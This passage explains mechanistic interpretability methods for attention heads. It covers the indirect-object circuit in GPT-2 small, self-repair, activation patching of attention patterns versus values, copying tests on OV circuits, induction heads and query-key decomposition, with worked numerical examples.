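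Next they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. The four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. The S stands for the subject of the last clause, "John". Patching all four paths moved some of the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

These four heads attend mainly to the second "John" and could be passing on its identity, the position of its earlier occurrence, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences that altered one or both kinds of information. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

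| Name information | Original position | Positions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", while exchanging the names alone only halved its preference for "Mary". The heads therefore mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred. This position seems to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentences made no difference.

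The last step was to find where this information comes from. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values pointed to four heads at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which usually help a model continue repeated text. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely. It finds B because a previous-token head has already written information about A at B's position, and the induction head uses that information in its key. Wang and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

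Patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with different names but the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that these heads supply the position. How they compute it is less certain, because Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' QK circuits compare tokens for identity.

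### A role that depends on another head's query

Calling head 8.6 an S-inhibition head is also a claim about the heads that read its output. Head 8.6 mostly outputs information about a position. That information suppresses "John" only because the name movers' query matrices turn it into a query that matches "Mary" better than "John". A later head with a different query matrix could use the same information to attend to "John".

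This is an example of composition, where a later head uses an earlier head's output in its query, key or value. Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by acting through the name movers' queries. It does not show which directions in the query carry the position, or what those directions match in the keys. So even an explanation that names only heads can depend on facts about queries and keys.

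### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name is repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. They left all the MLPs in place, so the test doesn't show which of them the task needs.

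Faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a model had two separate circuits and needed only one, either would look perfectly faithful alone. In fact, a version with only 13 of the 26 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

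$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If a circuit is complete, its logit difference should stay close to the model's whichever heads one removes from both. Wang and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the 13-head version did much worse. They then searched for the most damaging sets and found some for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

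The figure also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Miller and colleagues that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

A later experiment in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) supports the groups themselves. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues reasoned that if two heads do the same job, swapping their QK matrices, or their OV matrices, should barely change the model's predictions. They used a silhouette score to measure how well groupings fit the results of these swaps. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published groups scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28.

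They also found reason to doubt that head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small research model, is a previous-token head, as earlier work had called it. In 150 samples of ordinary text, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. A role that fits one set of prompts may therefore not fit others, including changed versions of the "Mary" and "John" sentences.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, other heads largely made up for the loss. The team repeated path patching on the damaged model to find these heads and chose eight, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "John". Even head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, pushed towards "Mary" after the knockout. "Backup" describes what these heads do after an intervention,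 and their normal contribution is less clear.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They replaced the output of entire attention layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less after the intervention. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

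Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads across several model families. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the removed head's direct effect. No fixed correction can therefore turn an ablation score into a direct effect.

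The final normalisation causes some of this compensation, even when no other head or MLP responds. Removing a head usually makes the final stream shorter, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. In an invented example, the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the later components do exactly what they did before and the remaining vector is scaled up by 2%, the new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$. The measured loss is then 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which tends to change the length most.

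Removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head's direct effect on it, and which number better measures the head's importance depends on why they differ. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3. That is the head's net effect in the intact model, so the ablation is accurate and the direct effect of 1 is an overestimate. If instead a backup head adds 0.7 only after the removal, the logit also falls by 0.3, but the original head contributed the full 1 in the intact model, so the ablation understates its importance.

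A low ablation score shows that the model can do without a head, but the model may still normally use that head. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the rest of the model usually compensates only partly for a missing head, so ablating an important one still tends to have a noticeable effect. Rushing and Nanda agree, but warn that a researcher may wrongly include or exclude heads whose scores are near the threshold.

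### Choosing heads together

If heads can stand in for one another, one can test several at once. A common approach is to rank heads individually and then combine the best. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, patched each of 1,152 heads on one set of prompt pairs, patched the highest-scoring heads together on a second set to decide how many to keep, and tested the final selection on a third. Using separate sets reduces the risk of choosing heads that scored well by chance. But two heads that back each other up can both rank near the bottom when patched individually.

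Zou and colleagues instead selected heads jointly. They were looking for heads that influence whether a model reports a change to its activations. Their method gives each head a mask value $m$, either 0 or 1, and sets its output to

$$z_{\text{patched}} = z + m\,(z' - z),$$

where $z$ is the head's output in the current run and $z'$ its output in the other run. Exactly $k$ heads have $m = 1$. Training changes which heads these are, to make the patched model give the desired answer, and leaves the model's own weights alone. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so each head also has a continuous score. The method patches the heads with the $k$ highest scores, but computes gradients as if the mask were the scores themselves. A head can therefore earn a place through its effect in combination with others, even if it does little alone.

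Patching enough heads at the right depth will probably change the answer no matter which heads they are. Zou and colleagues therefore compared each learned set with ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. Sets of 32 heads were the smallest that clearly did better than the random ones in all three models, both at triggering reports and at suppressing them. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads is 3% of all heads but a quarter of the 128 in the layers they searched, so whether the group counts as small depends on which total is used.

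In each model, separately trained masks for triggering and suppressing reports selected 32 heads each, with 16 to 18 in common. Chance would give about five to eight. The overlap suggests a shared core, but around half of each set depends on whether the patch triggers or suppresses reports. Joint selection was not always necessary, since patching heads individually was enough to find one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position the model reports.

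A set of heads selected together may not be the only set that works. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and fits all the gates together to improve a model's predictions on a task. It fits them once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. It classes a head as facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if the gate stays closed both times, and irrelevant if the gate follows the pressure.

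They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points on four Llama 3 models. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. However, fewer than 2% of heads in any model were facilitating in all ten fits on grammar tasks, compared with between 18% and 38% on mathematics tasks. Many heads are therefore useful only in combination with certain others, and a single fit can make their roles look more fixed than they are.

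### When heads share keys and values

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values, changes what counts as a single head. For query head $h$ in group $g$, the formulas become

$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(g)}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_i^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(g)}.$$

Each query head has its own query, attention pattern and block of the output matrix, but the query heads in a group share keys and values. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so each group has four query heads.

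The meaning of "one head" therefore depends on the intervention. Patching a query or a head's output affects one query head, but patching a shared key or value affects every head in the group. Researchers can avoid this by giving each query head its own copy. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes a patch that changes what one head reads but leaves the keys unchanged for the other three in its group. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, notes that the TransformerLens library makes separate copies of the key and value matrices so that researchers can number heads the same way in every model. Patching one copy isolates a single query head, but it creates a state that no input could produce, because in the real model every head in the group uses the same key.

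The sharing also complicates comparisons between models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia models, whose heads are all separate, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table lists the models in order of size and shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to do 80% of the possible damage on each task.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
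|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | not able to do it, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recall a fact | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(One passage in the paper gives eight removals instead of one for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.) Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is.

The counts may not be comparable, though. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to the sharing of key-value heads, since removing one disrupts all six or seven query heads that use it in these models. If each removal did this, a single removal in Qwen2.5 disrupted more query heads than the two to five needed in Pythia for the name task. The gap for facts would still be large.

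It is also unclear whether the heads Venkatesh found are specific to these tasks. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in layer 0, where damage can affect everything that follows. The control for the name task was a random head from a middle layer, but another head from layer 0 would have been a better test. The two families also differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

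Other behaviours in models with grouped-query attention involve many heads. Wessel studied how Gemma 2 2B completes patterns such as A B A with arbitrary words. Without examples, the model followed the rule 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 query heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 56%. Copying in the outputs of only nine of those heads raised it to 18%, and copying in the outputs of random heads left it below 1%.

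## Does a head act through where it looks or through what it carries?

Replacing a head's output replaces both the weights the head gives to earlier tokens and the values it collects from them, so if the answer changes, either could be responsible. Wang and colleagues separately examined the attention weights and the OV circuits of the name movers in GPT-2 small. One can also patch in only one part of the head's computation from another run.

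### What each patch holds fixed

A researcher can copy a head's attention pattern, values, query or keys from a second run and leave the rest as they were.

| Copied from the second run | Kept from the current run | What a changed answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Values | The head attends to different places in the two runs, and this matters |
| Values | Attention pattern | The head collects different content from the same places, and this matters |
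| Query | Keys and values | The destination token holds information that changes where the head attends |
| Keys | Query and values | The source tokens hold information that changes where the head attends |

In the last two cases, the head computes a new pattern from a mixture of old and new vectors. Copying the whole pattern combines the effects of queries and keys, so it can't show whether the effect came from the destination or the sources.

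An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The copied part may not matter, or it may matter but happen to be the same in both runs.

### An example with two sources

Suppose a head reads from two tokens, and each token would add a certain amount to the logit difference if it received all the attention. In the clean run, the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and these amounts are +4 and −4. In the corrupted run, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the amounts are +2 and −4.

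| Pattern | Values | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) | 3.2 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−4) | −2.4 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) | 1.4 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−4) | −2.8 |

Changing only the pattern shifts the output by −5.6, and changing only the values shifts it by −1.8. Together that would be −7.4, but the actual shift is −6.0. The remaining +1.4 is an interaction between the two changes. If $A_j$ is the weight on source $j$, $c_j$ is its contribution, and $\Delta$ means corrupted minus clean, then

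$$\Delta\text{output} = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, c_j}_{-5.6} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\, \Delta c_j}_{-1.8} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta c_j}_{+1.4}.$$

The interaction comes entirely from the first source. Its contribution before weighting falls by 2, which lowers the result by 1.8 when the head gives it a weight of 0.9 but only by 0.4 when the weight is 0.2. A token's content matters much less once the head has mostly stopped attending to it.

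Suppose someone now asks what percentage of the effect is "routing" and what percentage is "content". The answer depends on where the interaction goes:

| Method | Pattern | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Change the pattern first, then the values | 93% | 7% |
| Change the values first, then the pattern | 70% | 30% |
| Divide the interaction equally | 82% | 18% |

Every row adds up to 100% and describes the same head. Patching the parts separately has the same problem. Corrupting one part of the clean run gives 93% for the pattern and 30% for the values, which add up to 123%. Restoring one part of the corrupted run gives 70% and 7%, which add up to 77%. The values look more than four times as important in one direction as in the other. Reporting the two separate shifts and the interaction is more informative than reporting any single division.

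The example also assumes that the head affects the answer only by adding to it directly. In a real model, later layers process the head's output non-linearly, which can create further interactions.

### Pattern and content when a model counts symbols

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report separate patches of this kind for Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As. They measured how strongly the model preferred "various" to "successful" as the next word, though neither was correct. They wanted to find the heads that changed this preference when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

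For each way of ordering the symbols, they selected a set of heads and then patched the patterns and the OV side separately for representative heads from the set. If the full change is $\Delta$ and a patch produces a change of $\Gamma$, the score is

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

A score of 1 means the patch reproduces the change exactly. Overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting does, so a score of 0.88 could come from a patch that produced either 88% or 112% of the change.

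| Order of symbols | Heads patched | Pattern only | OV only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 10.2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Cs first | 19.6, 20.2, 13.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 17.3, 10.2, 15.10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 17.3, 14.7, 19.14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The two scores add up to more than 1 in every row, and Li and colleagues state that the scores do not divide the effect into parts. The heads with the highest pattern score, those for prompts with the Cs first, appear in none of the other rows, so these results are not evidence that reordering the symbols makes the same heads switch from carrying content to changing where they attend.

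When the Bs came first, head 10.2's attention to Bs minus its attention to Cs rose by 0.42 as the number of Bs increased. This difference would rise even if the head gave every position the same weight as before, because 100 positions that had held C now held B. Measuring attention without patching it could therefore have suggested that the head acts through where it looks. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the symbols writes roughly the average of their values, and that average changes with the count even when the attention pattern does not, which fits the high OV scores.

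### Patches that predict different answers

One way to avoid the problem of percentages is to design the two runs so that a pattern patch and an output patch should produce different answers. Wu, Hu and Zhang did this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) with looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. One of their models followed arrows between the nodes of a graph. Suppose the model is at node A in the current run, and the graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. In the second run, the model is at C, and the arrow from C leads to D.

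Patching in only the attention pattern from the second run should make a head attend to the entry for C but retrieve E, because the head still uses its own values. Patching in the head's whole output should bring over D. The pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that answered questions about people passing letters to one another, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

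Wu and colleagues also trained a linear layer that steered the graph model to take one further step by changing its internal state before the next loop. They then swapped attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input. Putting the steered patterns into the unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and putting the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. The patterns account for 37% of the gain from steering in the first swap and 52% in the second. Since each swap covered only one layer at one position, some of the remaining effect may have come through other attention patterns.

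The result was clearer in Ouro. Copying only the steered attention patterns into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering. Copying only the values gave no correct answers.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* extends the same idea to queries, keys and values. The model, Qwen3-VL, saw a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and answered questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The second run had a different image and asked about a different shape. The researchers patched heads at the token that names the shape:

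- With the queries of eight heads from the second run, the model answered the second run's question about its own image in 81.0% of cases.
- With the keys that eight heads read from the image, it answered its own question as if the shapes were arranged as in the second image, in 83.1% of cases.
- With both, it chose the panel that the second run had chosen, but gave the letter from its own image, in 95.0% of cases.

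This is good evidence that the query encodes the search target and the keys encode the contents of each panel. The third answer differs from the other two because the score is a product of query and key, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

The query patch had a less clean effect than the headline figure implies. In another 8.1% of cases, the model answered from the panel it had chosen in the second run, which a query could cause only if it already specified a location. Some queries could do so because the heads span several layers, and the later ones form their queries after earlier ones have begun to write the location into the stream.

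The results differed greatly between groups of heads in this model. The binding heads find the right panel, the relay heads carry its location to the last token of the prompt, and the gaze heads use that location to fetch the letter.

| Heads | Query from the second run | Values from the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Searches for the other shape (81.0%) | No change (95.4%) |
| Relay | No change (86.9%) | Moves to the other panel (87.5%) |
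| Gaze | Moves to the other panel (74.0%) | Gives the other image's letter from the same panel (93.7%) |

The binding queries come from the separately chosen set of eight heads, most of which are also binding heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* concludes that the binding heads' values carry a panel's location, and a given panel has the same location in both images. The patch therefore replaced the values with others that carried the same location, so the 95.4% doesn't mean that the values are unimportant.

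These results also don't show that the model needs the heads. When the researchers blocked the ten heads used in the combined query and key patch from attending to the image at the shape token, the model still answered correctly 85.3% of the time.

Models may also differ in how much they rely on changing their attention. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines cases where an image conflicts with what a model has learned. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the relevant heads' attention on the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the answer followed the image than when it followed prior knowledge. In PaliGemma the difference was only 0.05, and the paper concludes that the change in that model is in the representations. But a head can shift attention between parts of an image without changing the total, so patching the attention pattern would be a better test.

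### Does an OV circuit copy?

Patching values shows that a head carries something, but not how its OV circuit transforms it. Wang and colleagues tested for copying by passing names through the circuit and checking whether the same names came out near the top. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in the weights alone. In a one-layer model without MLPs, the matrix

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

gives the effect of attending to any token on the logit of any other. Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues.

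An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, as copying should. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so an excess of positive ones is evidence of copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspecting the larger entries of their matrices led to the same conclusion.

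Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit, however. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first column shows that attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, are not at right angles. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues mean only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues call the test strong evidence of copying but not proof.

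It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose a pronoun. These heads carry over part of a word's meaning without making the word itself more likely.

In deeper models, a head reads a residual stream that MLPs and other heads have already altered, so the token's embedding poorly approximates the head's input. This is one reason to run the test on actual activations, as Wang and colleagues did. Both tests also measure only the direct effect on the logits, so they miss other uses of a head's output, such as the position information that induction heads supply in the "Mary" and "John" task.

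### How one head changes another

The effect of composition depends on whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, key or value. Query and key composition both change where the later head attends. The S-inhibition heads, for example, affect the name movers through query composition. Value composition changes what the later head moves, so the two heads behave like a single head that carries information in two stages. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Two previous-token heads could together carry information from two tokens back, though each attends only one token back.

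Key composition is what makes a standard induction head possible. When A appears again after an earlier A B, the head's query matches the information about A that a previous-token head has added to the key at B, and its OV circuit then copies B. Without that information in the key, a head that matched identical tokens would attend to the earlier A and copy the wrong one. Ignoring layer normalisation, positions and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

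$$x_A^{\top} W_{QK}\,\big(x_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_A\big) = x_A^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_B + x_A^{\top} W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_A.$$

The last term doesn't involve B. If $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives a high score whenever the two As are the same token, the head will find whatever came after A, including a token that has never followed A before.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account in the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in the OV circuit, where they indicate copying, and in the last term of the score, where they indicate matching. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but the test could still have failed. Strong composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues, which would favour tokens that do not match.

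*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour, because the weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). This definition can be applied to any model, but it doesn't establish how the head finds the right token. In a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream, for instance, a head might look up the position of the earlier occurrence and attend one place after it.

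Interventions give some evidence about both stages of this mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes patching previous-token information from a partly trained model into one with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Even untrained heads can therefore make some use of this information, but the small rise suggests that most of the matching has to be learned.

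*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tests the later stage. Blocking only the induction pattern in a share of these heads hurt a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt about as much as removing the heads. The heads evidently depend on attending to the tokens the pattern selects. But the test doesn't separate the effect of where a head looks from the effect of what it carries, because blocking attention to a token also stops the head from receiving that token's value.

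### When the current token is hidden

An ordinary induction head can form its query from the current token, but this doesn't work in a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, because every hidden position starts with the same mask embedding. To study how such models perform induction, Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small models with two or three attention layers and no MLPs. They then removed layer normalisation from six of them with little loss of performance.

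Suppose the text contains X A Y in one place and X [mask] Y in another. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about X at both A and the mask. A head in the next layer forms its query from what was written at the mask and its key from what was written at A. The query and key match because both contain information about X, so the later head copies A to the mask. Another first-layer head does the same as the first with the next token, Y. This circuit uses query composition as well as key composition, and it works whether the complete passage comes before or after the masked one.

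Without layer normalisation, the attention score splits exactly into one term for each pair of earlier components:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b \big(x^{(a)}_{\text{mask}}\big)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x^{(b)}_{\text{source}}.$$

Here component $a$ supplies part of the query and component $b$ supplies part of the key. In the induction heads of all six models, the term in which the same kind of neighbour head supplied both was between 2.7 and 8.3 attention logits, the units of the score before softmax. Every other term was below 2.4.

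Adding 2.7 to one source's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 15, and adding 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000. This is only true if the other sources don't receive the same addition, because raising all the scores equally leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A large term in one score therefore isn't enough to show that the term directs the head's attention.

Ablations support the account. Catruna and Radoi measured induction by how much repetition raised the log probability of the right token, which was 3.5 to 4.7 nats (natural-log units) in the six models. Replacing the previous-token head's output with an average lowered this increase by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and replacing the next-token head's output lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. Each of these heads contributes to both the query and the key, so removing one can't show which contribution matters. The evidence for two kinds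 of composition comes instead from splitting the score.

Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the preference towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's. Either neighbour can therefore guide the prediction without the other.

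The evidence for copying is weaker. On a random sample of 26 tokens, the OV circuit of one induction head tended to raise the logit of the token it attended to. Over the full vocabulary, however, it gave the attended token the highest logit for only about one in five tokens. Each model has four or five induction heads, so no single head needs to give the right token the highest logit.

These were small models tested on random tokens, and it is still unknown whether larger diffusion models use the same circuit on ordinary text. Splitting the score this way identifies the heads whose outputs match, but not the directions within those outputs that produce the match.

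## What do a head's queries and keys match on?

A prompt might place nine objects in lettered boxes, with the jam in box Z, and end with a question about where the jam is. At the last token, a head gives most of its weight to "Z". An attention map, which plots the attention pattern, shows this weight but not the reason for it. The head's query may match "Z" because that box is associated with the jam itself, or because the jam and box Z both came second in the list. Either match would produce the same map, but if a researcher altered the information about order and left the objects' identities alone, only the match based on order would fail.

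In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found heads in Llama 3.1 8B that rely on both matches at once. Separating such matches requires splitting the attention score into parts and working out what each part responds to. Researchers have taken those parts from the head's weights, from contrasts between tokens, and from features learned from the model's activations.

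### Why query and key directions come in pairs

The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, $W_{QK}$, so doubling the first number of every query and halving the first number of every key would not change any score. We therefore learn little from a query being large in some direction unless we also know which keys are large in that direction.

Softmax makes some parts of the score irrelevant. GPT-2 adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key, which the formulas so far have left out. With the biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score times $\sqrt{d_h}$ is

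$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + b_Q^{\top}W_K x_j + x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}b_K + b_Q^{\top} b_K.$$

The last two terms are the same for every source $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $b_Q^{\top}W_K x_j$ depends only on the source, so it makes the head attend more to some tokens than others, whatever the current token is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) similarly splits each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part. Combining the average query with the token-specific keys shows which tokens a head attends to more in general. Combining the token-specific queries and keys shows which pairs of tokens have unusually strong attention between them.

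### Splitting the matrix into paired directions

Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head with $d_h = 64$, it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{64}\sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot x_i)(v_r\cdot x_j).$$

Each piece pairs a direction $u_r$ at the destination with a direction $v_r$ at the source, and the singular value $\sigma_r$ sets how strongly they interact. Suppose two pairs have singular values of 3 and 1. If the destination's components along the two $u_r$ directions are 2 and −1, and the source's components along the two $v_r$ directions are 1 and 2, the pairs contribute $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ and $1 \times (-1) \times 2 = -2$ to the score. Reversing the signs of both $u_r$ and $v_r$ leaves the score unchanged, so a negative component on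 one side can raise or lower the score, depending on the sign of the component on the other side.

This sum is exact for every matrix, including a random one, so its existence is not evidence that its directions mean anything. The $u_r$ must also be at right angles to one another, as must the $v_r$. If a head matches on two properties whose directions are not at right angles, the decomposition may mix the two properties.

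Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested whether a few of these directions are enough for a task. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. On the "Mary" and "John" task, about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones, reproduced the model's predictions much less well. The method did less well on a task that involves comparing numbers, where the exact-match score was only 0.33.

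They then examined head 9.6, one of the name movers, and found directions with different apparent functions:

- Direction 7 separates names, which average +3.52 along it, from action words such as "went", which average −4.44.
- Direction 28 responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one example "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
- Direction 1 responds almost entirely to the first token of the text.

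A single head may therefore do several things that its label leaves out. But these examples mostly describe what activates a direction, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role. They could switch the model's choice between "he" and "she" by scaling single directions, but that experiment concerned what components write to the logits, not what queries match.

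### Tracing what causes a head to attend

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, combine the singular directions with the earlier components that write along them. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head that gives high weight to one source token, and looks for what it would take to make that weight fall. For the destination side, it works as follows:

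1. Choose the head, the destination token and the source token.
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction $u_r$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500 candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold.

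The source side works the same way with the directions $v_r$, except that each removal applies to every source token at once, because the source tokens compete for attention.

To take that competition into account in the ranking, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up from zero and adds up each candidate's influence along the way. If a candidate contributes $c_j$ to the score of source $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the weight on that source when all the scores are multiplied by $t$, its effect on the chosen source $s$ is

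$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_j\Big)\,dt.$$

The bracket is the amount the candidate adds to the chosen source's score minus the weighted average of what it adds to every source's score. A candidate that raises every score equally leaves the attention pattern unchanged and gets exactly zero.

The threshold is a constant divided by the number of available sources. For the name task, Franco and colleagues set the constant to 2.5, so with 20 sources the weight must fall below 0.125, which is two and a half times an equal share. They chose the constant by inspecting the distribution of attention weights. A lower constant gives larger circuits.

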